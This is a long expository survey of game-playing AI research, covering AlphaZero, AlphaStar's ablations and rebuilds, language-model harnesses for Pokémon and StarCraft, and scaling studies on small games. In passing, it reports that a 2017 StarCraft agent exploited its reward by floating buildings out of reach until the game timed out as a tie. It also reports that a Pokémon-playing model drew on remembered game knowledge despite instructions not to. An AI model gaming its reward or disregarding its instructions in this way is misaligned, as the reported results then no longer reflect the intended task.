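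After the search, training moves the network's probabilities towards the moves the search tried most often. The network learns to give high probabilities immediately to moves that the search needed many simulations to find, and this improves the next search. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In 2019, MuZero replaced the rules in its search with a learned model that predicts the consequences of moves, and it also mastered Atari games.

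DeepMind removed human knowledge at each step, but the number of parts didn't always fall. MuZero still has a hand-written search, and it has an extra learned component where AlphaZero had the rules. AlphaStar, by contrast, has no search but relies heavily on human games.

| System | Joint training | Tested on the whole task | A single method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular StarCraft bots | No | Yes, in bot competitions | No |
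| AlphaStar | Yes, for each race's network | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Five | Yes, except for scripted decisions | No, the game was reduced | Nearly, for the learned part |
| AlphaGo | No, separate networks and a search | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero | One network inside a hand-written search | Yes | Nearly: learning and search |
| MuZero | As AlphaZero, plus a learned model | Yes | Nearly: learning and search |

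### The bitter lesson

The history of these programs suggests that people may build solutions to large problems out of components only until they have enough computing power to do without them. Sutton, who invented TD(λ), argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge.

Sutton's first example is chess, where deep search won in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

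Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if the available computation were fixed. Under that assumption, adding human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a system, and it does help at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, above all search and learning, eventually overtake systems built on specialised human knowledge. An agent with hand-written build orders might win a comparison limited to 10 million steps of play and lose one at a trillion. A small benchmark may therefore favour components that will be useless when more computation is available.

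The essay is limited as evidence because Sutton chose cases in which scale won and doesn't count the general methods that failed to improve with more computation. "The long run" also has no fixed length, and a team that needs a strong player next year may reasonably prefer what works now.

Even if Sutton is right, the objection applies only to components such as an economy module or a combat module, which build a person's view of StarCraft into the program. An LSTM contains no such view, and a rule for choosing opponents can be used in any two-player game. Sutton wants researchers to build in general methods for discovering things, and he counts convolution, a component, among the few ideas that modern vision systems kept. So large solutions still consist of components, as the premise says, but the components that last are likely to be general.

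AlphaStar is a mixed case, because most of its network is general but its strategy statistics came from knowledge of StarCraft. Sutton could reply that an agent with enough computation wouldn't need them, just as AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games. DeepMind's experiment without human data doesn't refute this, since each agent trained for only 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the full amount.

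### When joint training fails

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) argues that connecting all the parts of a system and training them together can go badly wrong. The approach is attractive if general learning methods win in the long run. But engineers divide a problem when they design a network, giving it one part for vision, another for memory and another for planning, and joint training does not enforce this division. Nothing makes the memory part learn to remember, and while the other parts are still random, the training signals that reach it are close to meaningless.

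Glasmachers demonstrated this with a deliberately trivial task. A module with 94 weights receives one of ten symbols, passes it through only four units and has to output the same symbol. One module learns this easily. Glasmachers then chained several modules together, each feeding its output to the next, and trained them jointly. Each extra module increased training time roughly tenfold. With five modules, eight out of ten runs hadn't succeeded after a billion updates.

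The small modules also impaired the training of a standard network for reading handwritten digits. On its own, the network was right about 99.3% of the time. With two modules attached to its output, only three runs in ten learned to recognise all the digits, and with four, no run learned anything useful.

The last experiment is closer to game playing. A robot on a small grid has to choose five moves in advance, as in the board game RoboRally. There are only 4⁵, or 1,024, possible plans, and 25 of them reach the goal. The agent has a world model, which predicts what each move will do, and an action selector, which uses the predictions to choose a plan. When Glasmachers trained the two together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoids every penalty. This happened because the selector needed a good model to find the goal, but the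 model could learn about the goal only if the selector went there. When Glasmachers trained the model first, on random moves, and then the selector, both learned without trouble.

This shows that joint training can fail even when each part can learn its job separately, but large practical systems may not fail in the same way. Glasmachers acknowledges that the examples are contrived and that no general replacement for joint training is available. The small modules also lack the shortcuts of a residual network, which help training signals pass through many layers. Two years later, DeepMind trained AlphaStar's network jointly with great success.

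DeepMind, however, started AlphaStar's reinforcement learning from a network already trained by imitation, not from random weights. Every part of the network had a reasonable starting point, so none had to learn from noise from untrained parts. The whole network learned together in both stages, so this differs from training one module at a time, but it addresses a similar problem. Sutton and Glasmachers can therefore both be right, since people may still need to decide what a system learns first even if they don't need to tell it what to know about StarCraft.

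### Language models and their harnesses

Language models are harder to place on these scales. The model is one jointly trained network, but developers train it mostly on text, images and tasks other than the game. To play, it needs a harness, and the people who write the harness can put a great deal of game knowledge into it. If the combination wins, it isn't obvious how much the model contributed.

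The Pokémon games have become the best-documented example. They are long single-player role-playing games in which the player catches and trains creatures, solves puzzles and defeats a series of champions. In 2025, Claude's developer, Anthropic, streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet trying to finish *Pokémon Red*. The model needed an on-screen overlay to make sense of the game's blocky graphics, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, and it never finished. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the near-identical *Pokémon Blue* that May, but with a stronger harness. Because the Claude runs used a weaker harness, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* considers them a better test of the underlying model than similar projects.

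*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini models went on to finish the game with progressively less help from their harness. One of the later runs had no small map, no ready-made helpers for path-finding and boulder puzzles, and no prepared list of walkable squares, though the model could still write its own path-finding programs.

David Hershey of Anthropic, who developed Claude's harness, removed some hints about the graphics and a second copy of Claude that had checked the player's decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the last cave, Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months, largely because it failed to recognise the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and allowed more button presses per turn. Opus 4.7 finished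 the game in May 2026.

Nobody can say exactly how much of that success came from the model, because Hershey didn't run the older models with the new harness. The extra button presses also make step counts hard to compare. The best evidence for the model's own contribution is that Opus 4.7 recognised the switches without zooming in.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, from screenshots alone, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. The blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* tested part of this with a harness of about 800 lines of code. The harness gave the model a screenshot and the model's own notes, let it press buttons or rewrite the notes, and had it summarise its history every 20 turns. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges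 after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This was a single run through the opening of the game, but it shows that the model needed little software to make steady progress.

The model still had knowledge of the game that wasn't on the screen. Its instructions were not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but in its reasoning it predicted which creature its rival would choose before the rival chose. Later it tried to recall an opponent's team from the original game. Removing maps and hints from the harness therefore doesn't remove what the model learned about the game in training. That knowledge is in its weights, so nobody can switch it off to measure its effect.

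A strong harness can also make up for a more limited player. In September 2026 a decision model called Jev, which isn't a language model, finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev picked from a list of choices and that Claude Opus 5 guided it when it got stuck.

The Pokémon runs are good evidence that stronger models need less help with seeing and finding their way. They are weaker evidence about how much each part of a harness contributes, because the model and the harness usually changed at the same time. The two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 give a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same. Its scores differed by 37 points, so even one of the strongest models of 2026 depended heavily on how the harness handled its memory.

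Some models now build the missing parts themselves. The four Gemini 4 agents that beat Minecraft relied on programs they wrote as they played. That run was less of a single method than using the model alone, but the model, not an engineer, chose which programs to write.

Researchers could learn more from an ablation, in which they remove parts of a harness one at a time. The LessWrong post describes Pokémon as too long and expensive for rigorous testing, but other long games now cost a moderate amount to run. The Minecraft run used an estimated $520 of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game *Portal* for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. At that price, ten runs with a tool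 and ten without it would cost about $11,400. Smaller games cost even less, and lmgame-Bench, a collection of small games for language models, lets researchers switch parts of the harness on and off.

Such results could go out of date quickly. A test of the zoom tool on Opus 4.6 might have shown that it was valuable, because that model had a lot of trouble with the switches, but the same test on Opus 4.7 in Victory Road would probably have shown little benefit.

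## What small tests did and did not reveal about AlphaStar's parts

DeepMind tested agents on small pieces of StarCraft II in 2017 and 2018, before it built AlphaStar. It later measured how much several of AlphaStar's components contributed. These results let us check whether knowing the components helped anyone guess how to combine them.

### The seven mini-games

Vinyals and colleagues released the 2017 software with seven mini-games, each played on a small map with a time limit. In *MoveToBeacon*, one soldier scores a point whenever it reaches a beacon. In *CollectMineralShards*, two soldiers pick up scattered minerals, and in *FindAndDefeatZerglings*, three soldiers explore a map and kill the enemies they find. In *DefeatRoaches*, nine soldiers fight four stronger enemies and get reinforcements after each victory. *DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings* is similar, but its enemies require different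 tactics. *CollectMineralsAndGas* tests resource gathering. In *BuildMarines*, the agent has to produce workers, gather resources and construct two kinds of building before it can train soldiers.

The team trained three kinds of network on every mini-game for 600 million steps, with 100 different settings for each. A novice-level DeepMind game tester and a grandmaster played the same mini-games for comparison.

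The agents did well at moving and reasonably well at fighting. They beat the novice at *DefeatRoaches* by 101 points to 41. On *BuildMarines*, however, the best of the trained agents averaged 6 points and the grandmaster 133. Vinyals and colleagues also tried many networks with random, untrained weights, and the best of these averaged 8, more than any trained agent.

*StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* considers *BuildMarines* the mini-game closest to the full game, and its agents did no better in the full game. None of the three kinds of network won a game against the easiest built-in opponent. When the reward was based only on the result, the most successful agent learned to lift its buildings into the air, out of the enemy's range, until the 30-minute limit made the game a tie. When the reward was based on the running score, most agents kept their first workers mining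 and built nothing.

A researcher who looked only at the battles would have been far too optimistic about the full game. In *BuildMarines*, the agents had trouble with long sequences of construction even when nobody was attacking them, so its results were a better warning of how hard the full game would be.

### Self-attention before AlphaStar

A year later, *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) tested self-attention, the method AlphaStar uses to relate units to one another. Several of these researchers, including Vinyals, also worked on AlphaStar, so they could apply what they learned directly to the larger system.

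The first test was an artificial puzzle called Box-World, in which an agent walks around a small room with coloured keys and locked boxes. Most boxes hold a key to another box, and one holds a gem. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box makes the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers trained a "relational" agent with self-attention and a control agent with extra convolutional layers instead. The relational agent solved more than 98% of the puzzles and the control agent less than 75%. The training puzzles required opening at most four boxes in a row. On puzzles that required six, eight or ten, the relational agent still solved more than 88%, while the control agent solved 5% of those that required six and none of the longer ones.

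They then trained both agents on the StarCraft II mini-games. The 2017 column below gives the best average among the three kinds of network.

| Mini-game | Best trained agent, 2017 | Control agent, 2018 | Relational agent, 2018 | Novice | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MoveToBeacon* | 26 | 27 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| *CollectMineralShards* | 104 | 187 | 196 | 133 | 177 |
| *FindAndDefeatZerglings* | 49 | 61 | 62 | 46 | 61 |
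| *DefeatRoaches* | 101 | 295 | 303 | 41 | 215 |
| *DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings* | 96 | 602 | 736 | 729 | 727 |
| *CollectMineralsAndGas* | 3,978 | 5,055 | 4,906 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| *BuildMarines* | 6 | 120 | 123 | 138 | 133 |

The relational agent outscored the grandmaster on four of the seven mini-games. But self-attention explains little of the improvement since 2017, because the control agent, which had none, did nearly as well on most of the mini-games, slightly better on *CollectMineralsAndGas*, and scored 120 on *BuildMarines*. Zambaldi and colleagues credit a better learning algorithm, better settings, longer training (10 billion steps instead of 600 million), an improved network and a new way of choosing actions. The new agents chose the type of action first and let it influence the details, which the 2017 agents had chosen independently. Since all of this changed at once, the results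 don't show which change mattered most. An earlier attempt that tuned the old algorithm's settings automatically had scored 0 on *BuildMarines*, which suggests that better settings alone weren't enough.

Self-attention made a clear difference on only one StarCraft mini-game, *DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings*. It made a much larger difference in Box-World, a puzzle that looks nothing like StarCraft but was designed to require reasoning about relations between objects. DeepMind later found that the Transformer made a large difference in AlphaStar too. The scales aren't comparable, but Box-World seems to have been a better guide to AlphaStar than the mini-games were, perhaps because it isolated one ability.

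The mini-games were a less reliable guide to whether AlphaStar needed memory. Zambaldi and colleagues said a form of LSTM, a memory component, was critical in the mini-games because an agent that couldn't remember which path it had chosen was prone to choose the same one again. But when Mathieu and colleagues later trained AlphaStar's network to imitate people, it played better without memory.

### What the mini-games left out

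The mini-games did not show that AlphaStar would need to learn from human games. A mini-game gives points for each small success, such as collecting a mineral or killing an enemy, so an agent can find a useful action by chance and improve from there. The full game gives only a single result at the end. Failure on the full game led Vinyals and colleagues to suggest in 2017 that human replays might be needed, and they were already training networks on 800,000 of them to predict players' actions and the winner.

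DeepMind's mini-games couldn't have shown the need for a league either. Their enemies follow a script and don't adapt to exploit the agent's weaknesses, so the two sides can't fall into a cycle of counter-strategies. A hundred more scenarios of this kind wouldn't have helped. The collection needed a scenario in which the opponent also learns, which could have been tiny, since even rock-paper-scissors reveals the problem when both players learn.

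### AlphaStar's ablations

DeepMind ran AlphaStar's ablations on a reduced problem that still used complete games. The agents played Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and reinforcement learning stopped after 10 billion steps. Experiments that were not about the league included only main agents, which played half their games against themselves and half against opponents chosen by the prioritised rule.

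To rate the agents, Vinyals and colleagues had them play against a fixed group of opponents. Seventeen followed hand-picked strategies, such as building flying units early. The others were the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters from the full training run. Each Elo rating came from 11,000 games, which is enough to rate one trained agent precisely but doesn't show how much the rating would change if DeepMind trained the same version again.

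DeepMind judged the network by how often an agent trained only by imitation beat "elite", the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. It judged the update rules by how often an agent beat a fixed set of ten league exploiters.

| Component added | Before | After | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from the imitation policy | 149 | 1,020 | Elo |
| Penalty for departing from that policy | 1,020 | 1,400 | Elo |
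| Strategy statistic z | 1,400 | 1,540 | Elo |
| Main exploiters | 1,540 | 1,693 | Elo |
| League exploiters | 1,693 | 1,824 | Elo |
| Choosing when to act next | 0% | 7% | Wins against elite |
| Pointer network | 7% | 36% | Wins against elite |
| Transformer | 36% | 71% | Wins against elite |
| Scatter connections | 71% | 87% | Wins against elite |
| TD(λ) for the critic | 49% | 73% | Wins against ten exploiters |
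| UPGO | 73% | 82% | Wins against ten exploiters |
| Opponent's observations for the critic | 22% | 82% | Wins against ten exploiters |

Human data mattered most, both as a starting point and during reinforcement learning. An agent trained only to imitate people was rated 936. Reinforcement learning from there added just 84 points when the agent was free to forget what it had imitated, but 604 with the penalty and the strategy statistic.

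Among the update rules, giving the critic information about the opponent's side of the game during training had the largest effect. The mini-games did not reveal this because they have no opposing player.

DeepMind added the parts of the network in one order and did not report results for any other. The Transformer's gain of 35 points was therefore measured with a pointer network already in place and no scatter connections. The Transformer might have added more or less if it had been introduced earlier or later, because the gain from one component can depend on which others are present.

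The league results need similar caution. The opponents used for the ratings included 20 league exploiters, so an agent that had practised against exploiters was better prepared for this test. DeepMind also scored whole leagues on how hard they were to exploit. The score was 6% with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter, so the choice of opponents probably does not explain the whole improvement.

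### The surprise about speed

AlphaStar may take at most 22 actions in five seconds. DeepMind trained agents under different limits and found that a stricter limit hurt performance but a looser one did not improve it.

| Limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Elo |
|---|---|
| No actions allowed | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

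Halving the number of actions allowed weakened the agent by only 4 points, but doubling it weakened the agent by 129. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents learned to perfect their control of soldiers in battle instead of learning varied strategies. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the limit made no difference to the strength of an agent trained only by imitation. If the explanation is right, the limit affects what an agent learns more than what it can do once trained.

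A small test of battles would probably have led to the opposite conclusion. A scenario such as *DefeatRoaches* has no wider strategy to neglect, so quicker control of each soldier should only help.

### Why one measure was not enough

DeepMind also compared four ways of choosing opponents. It measured each agent's Elo rating and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

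| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, the hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| The current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half the current version, half the hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play had an Elo rating only 21 points below the mixture's, a gap that corresponds to the stronger agent winning about 53% of games. But the agent trained by plain self-play typically lost more often than not to some earlier version of itself, because it had lost the ability to counter a strategy it could once handle.

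An Elo rating can hide this because one troublesome opponent among many hardly affects it, although anyone who copied that opponent would usually win.

The lowest win rate would also have misled DeepMind if it had been the only measure. Fictitious self-play scored well on it but produced agents that were nearly 400 points weaker. Together, the two measures support the mixture, which combines the fast progress of self-play with regular practice against old opponents.

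### Two attempts with less computing power

If DeepMind's guesses about AlphaStar's components were right, other teams should have found the same components useful. Two Chinese teams rebuilt AlphaStar with far less computing power, each for one race and one map.

Researchers at Tencent built *TStarBot-X*, which plays Zerg, and began by copying AlphaStar's league as faithfully as they could. AlphaStar's league had produced training data about 73 times as fast as theirs did. In several attempts, the copy's main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. A team that had tried the league only at this scale could reasonably have concluded that the method didn't work.

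Tencent's researchers traced part of the problem to the rule for resetting exploiters. AlphaStar's exploiters were regularly reset to the imitation policy and could catch up with the main agents within one training period. Tencent had less computing power and a weaker imitation policy, so its exploiters fell behind and stopped being useful opponents. The team therefore started some exploiters from an earlier exploiter slightly weaker than the main agent, and others from policies that had imitated one particular human strategy.

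The Tencent team also wrote six rules to guide the main agent in training, such as producing a unit that can detect invisible enemies after seeing a Lurker, which attacks while invisible. It also added a penalty for differing too much from the agent's own version from about 12 hours earlier. In AlphaStar, a penalty for departing from the imitation policy had been worth 380 points, but the Tencent researchers thought that staying close to their weaker imitation policy was holding the agent back. The value of such a penalty depends on how good the policy it keeps the agent close to is.

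In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger, the rules helped slightly, and the new penalty helped a lot. After 57 days of training, the agent won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players. Both Masters played Zerg, which wasn't their usual race.

The other rebuild, StarCraft Commander (SCC), plays Terran. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) also found plain self-play insufficient and kept the league. Their exploiters, too, took longer and longer to train from the imitation policy, so they copied the current main agent and rewarded the copy for following a specific human strategy. This "agent branching" helped with an early attack that human players often use. Exploiters rarely discovered this attack from wins and losses alone, and without a good exploiter the main agent would have had little practice defending against it.

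SCC did not use hand-written rules like Tencent's. In June 2020 it beat two professional champions, both 2–0. Each of its agents had roughly 30 years of play, compared with 200 for each of AlphaStar's.

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races played | All three | Zerg | Terran |
| Human games available | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 |
| Weights in the network | 139 million | 20 million | 49 million |
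| Learning from wins and losses | V-trace, TD(λ), UPGO | Mainly V-trace and UPGO | PPO |
| League with exploiters | Yes | Yes, with new kinds | Yes, with branching |
| Length of league training | 44 days | 57 days | 58 days |

Both teams kept imitation, the strategy statistic, the penalty for leaving the imitation policy, and exploiters. Their networks kept a Transformer-like part for the units, an LSTM and a pointer network. The learning rule was easier to replace. SCC used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and the Tencent team saw little difference between PPO and V-trace over five days when it combined each with UPGO. Much of the network's size was also unnecessary. Wang and colleagues halved the width and height of the map with almost no effect on imitation.

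The Tencent team also tried removing the Transformer, using only the map to relate units to one another. The resulting agent tended to move soldiers in close groups and rarely controlled one or two separately. The win rate alone wouldn't have revealed what the Transformer contributed.

SCC's imitation experiments show that a small test can mislead when components interact. Wang and colleagues trained on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 human games, and in each case the best win rate against the elite opponent was slightly above 70%. The largest set gave better results only when the team doubled the batch size, the number of examples used in each update, so a test at the original batch size alone would have wrongly suggested that more games don't help. Training on 17,173 games by higher-rated players raised the win rate to about 85%, and the final imitation agent, which combined these lessons, exceeded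 97%.

The two rebuilds suggest that AlphaStar's general plan was sound, and that details such as when to reset an exploiter had to be worked out again at a different scale. Neither proves that any component is necessary, because both teams started from AlphaStar's design and changed several things at once.

### An easier interface

The ablations also leave out a large change to the interface between 2017 and 2019. In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Ruo-Ze Liu (2021), who had led the mini-AlphaStar project, contrasts AlphaStar's list of units with the human-like interface of 2017, where an agent had to click on a unit before giving it an order.

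Liu worked out the difference for a simple task, building up a Protoss economy at the start of a game. With the human-like interface, one useful step takes three actions in a row, each with 5 × 65,536 possibilities, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ combinations. With the list of units, the same step takes one action with about 17 million possibilities, roughly two billion times fewer. When Liu trained agents on the task, only the one with the list improved.

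DeepMind's ablations can't show how much of the advance from no wins to Grandmaster came from the components they tested, because every version already had the easier interface. The closest thing to a test of the interface's effect is a camera experiment, in which an imitation agent beat the elite opponent in 87% of games with AlphaStar's camera restrictions and 96% without them. The easier interface wasn't enough by itself. The agent trained without human data also had it, but was rated far below the "very easy" built-in opponent.

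Liu also went through 90 of AlphaStar's games and found mistakes that its rating doesn't reveal. In one game, AlphaStar's army repeatedly walked into invisible Lurkers for several minutes, although AlphaStar could have built a unit to detect them. One of Tencent's six rules covers this situation. In another game, an opponent won with a slight variation on a well-known early attack that AlphaStar had otherwise learned to stop. Liu concludes that AlphaStar is easy to exploit and lacks reasoning and planning. Individual games show that such weaknesses exist, but not how often opponents could exploit them.

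### StarCraft II agents in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent agents rely on language models, which were trained on text about StarCraft but not by playing it in a league. They are often tested in TextStarCraft II, a 2024 environment that describes the game in words and accepts written commands. The game's built-in AI has ten difficulty levels, the top three of which cheat. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) reports that most of the models first tested in TextStarCraft II beat level 5.

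The agents' task is easier than AlphaStar's in some ways. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) notes that TextStarCraft II shifts the focus from detailed control of units to high-level strategy. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that includes StarCraft II among other video games, pauses the game while the model generates its response. The agents also get human knowledge in a different way than AlphaStar did. The baseline agent in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) gets expert knowledge in its instructions, along with a short plan to gather resources, build an army and attack with concentrated forces.

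One of these projects, *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), tested how components combine. It gives an agent a model that predicts, in words, what the player will see after a proposed action. The agent suggests an action, looks at the prediction and revises its choice. This raised its win rate by 30%, 15% and 30% against levels 5, 6 and 7. The paper then combines the model with an existing method that summarises the game so far, and the two together performed best. The guess that these separately developed components would work well together was right, and it was tested on the game itself rather than on a mini-game.

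(The level numbers are a better guide than the names. Level 5 is "Hard" in this paper and "Harder" in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*.)

Agents trained in leagues can beat much stronger opponents than these. Wang and colleagues tested SCC against level 10 of StarCraft II's built-in AI, which sees the whole map and gathers resources faster than the rules allow. SCC won at least 96 of 100 games for every combination of three maps and three enemy races, although its league training had used only one map and one race.

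## When results on small problems hold on larger ones

Researchers have run experiments to measure how well results on small problems carry over to larger ones, mostly with games that take little compute to play at several sizes. Their findings suggest that results are more likely to carry over when the problem gets harder smoothly as it grows, the same bottleneck holds the agent back at every size, and researchers test several small sizes instead of one. The StarCraft II mini-games were not designed to measure how well results carry over to the full game.

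### Predicting results on larger Hex boards

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Researchers can make the game harder just by using a larger board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method of self-play and search, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training and used about 700 million games to rate them. He set the rating for perfect play at zero, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, as the reference.

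For each board, Jones then found the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training computation. The curves had the same shape on every board. Ratings stayed near the level of random play at first, then rose steadily, and levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part, they approximately followed

Elo = 510 log₁₀ C − 430 n − 4,400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and n is the width of the board. Ten times as much computation adds 510 points. Making the board one cell wider costs 430 points, and making up for this takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much computation. Perfect play on a 9 × 9 board therefore takes about 49 times as much computation as on 7 × 7, and more than 100,000 times as much as on 3 × 3.

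Curves that Jones fitted only to the smaller boards accurately predicted the results on the larger ones. The prediction error fell exponentially as Jones added more small boards to the fit. Estimating how fast the required compute grows with board size takes at least two boards, and checking that the growth rate stays the same takes a third.

The method worked because results changed smoothly between 3 × 3 and 9 × 9 boards. Jones had thought there might be a jump at some board size, where the game became complex enough for an important new idea to help, but found none. This smoothness could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. Smoothness also depends on what researchers measure. In Connect-X, the winner under perfect play changes irregularly with board size, so nobody could extrapolate it from small boards to larger ones.

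Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). These results support the link, but because they come from separate games, they don't test the effect of board size.

Jones's curves predict how much computation one method needs, but not which method is best or what a different game will require. Jones's networks didn't cycle between strategies during self-play, so they needed no league. Jones didn't know whether this was due to the game, the small boards, the small networks or the unusually large batches of training data. A test on Hex would have wrongly suggested that a StarCraft II agent needs no league.

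### Comparing methods at several sizes

Testing methods on problems of several sizes can also help researchers choose between them. In an invented example, methods A and B both learn to play a board game perfectly, and the table shows how many seconds of computing time each needs.

| Board | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 × 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 | 100 | 500 |
| 6 × 6 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
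| 7 × 7 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| 8 × 8 | 100,000 | 62,500 |

A researcher who tested only the 3 × 3 board would choose A, which is 20 times as fast there. Testing the three smallest boards would still show A to be faster on all of them, but it would also show that A's running time grows tenfold with each increase in board size, while B's grows only fivefold. These growth rates are enough to predict that B will be faster on 8 × 8.

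*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes bsuite, a collection of small tests built by DeepMind researchers. Each test should isolate one ability and finish within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. It should also come in many sizes, so that researchers can see how an agent's performance changes as the problem grows.

One of the tests measures how long an agent can remember a single fact. The agent sees one of two signals at the first step and has to choose the matching action at step N, with N between 1 and 100. DQN, which has no memory, failed whenever N was more than 1. An actor–critic agent with a memory did well up to 30 steps but was no better than chance beyond that, because its training passed error signals back through only 30 steps. Someone who had tested it at 5, 10 and 20 steps would have expected it to manage 40 as well. Testing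 several sizes therefore isn't enough to predict performance at larger ones if the difficulty jumps above the largest size tested.

Another test, "deep sea", measures exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, but an agent that goes right every time gets a reward of 1 at the end. An agent that moves at random has a 2⁻ᴺ chance of finding that reward. With N = 10 the chance is 1 in 1,024, so the agent will find the reward about ten times in 10,000 attempts. With N = 20 it will probably not find it at all in that many attempts.

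An agent that explores poorly can still solve a small grid by luck. Of the three learning agents that Osband and colleagues compared, only Bootstrapped DQN did well on large grids. It trains several networks to estimate how uncertain it is, and uses that estimate to guide its exploration. The number of networks also mattered more on large grids. Only versions with ten or more could solve them, and they did so reliably.

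Osband and colleagues compare their tests to unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. Suppose a team thinks poor exploration is holding back its agent in a large game. It adds a new exploration method, spends days and thousands of dollars on training, and sees no improvement. Either the method doesn't improve exploration, or exploration wasn't the problem. A small test can show whether the method explores better, and running DQN on all of bsuite cost less than $6 in 2019.

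The small test can't show whether exploration is what limits the agent in the large game. Osband and colleagues don't compare bsuite scores with results on large games, so their paper gives more support to the claim that small tests can isolate an ability than to the claim that improving this ability will make a large agent stronger.

### Repeating an Atari study on small tasks

The 2018 algorithm Rainbow adds six improvements to DQN, which learns to predict the value of each action. For example, Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often, and it predicts how likely different future rewards are instead of only their average. Its makers tested it on 57 Atari games. By a later estimate, training on one game took about five days on a specialised processor, so five runs of every game took about 1,425 days of processor time, not counting tuning.

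Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) asked in *Revisiting Rainbow* whether Rainbow's makers would have reached the same conclusions with small experiments. They used four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Each took less than two hours on an ordinary processor. They also used MinAtar, which has simplified versions of five Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. A MinAtar run took 12 to 14 hours on the specialised processor, so ten runs of all five games took about 650 hours, roughly a fiftieth of the Atari figure.

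Like the original Rainbow paper, *Revisiting Rainbow* tested each improvement by adding it to DQN separately and removing it from the full Rainbow agent. It also found that the best overall agent combines all six. But predicting the whole range of future rewards, which had been clearly useful on Atari, had mixed effects on the small tasks. Adding it to DQN sometimes made the agent worse, as in the MinAtar game *Freeway*, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes made the agent better, as in *Seaquest*. Yet it seemed essential for landing a simulated spacecraft, one of the control tasks. A researcher who tested only one small task could have concluded that this improvement was harmful or that it was essential, depending on the task.

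Results also differed between the two groups of small tasks. A newer way of representing the range of rewards did worse than Rainbow's original one on the control tasks but generally better on MinAtar. Obando-Ceron and Castro suggest that the newer version helps more in networks with convolutional layers, which they used for MinAtar but not for the control tasks. If they are right, MinAtar is the better guide to full Atari games on this question, because agents for those games also use convolutional layers.

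Their most useful result was a discovery that they then checked at full size. DQN normally learns with the *Huber loss*, which measures how bad a prediction error e is by

L(e) = e²/2 if |e| ≤ 1, and |e| − 1/2 otherwise.

The Huber loss is meant to stop a few large errors from dominating training. It counts an error of 4 seven times as much as an error of 1, whereas the squared error counts it 16 times as much. On all the small tasks, however, the squared error gave much better results, and DQN with this one change sometimes beat the full Rainbow.

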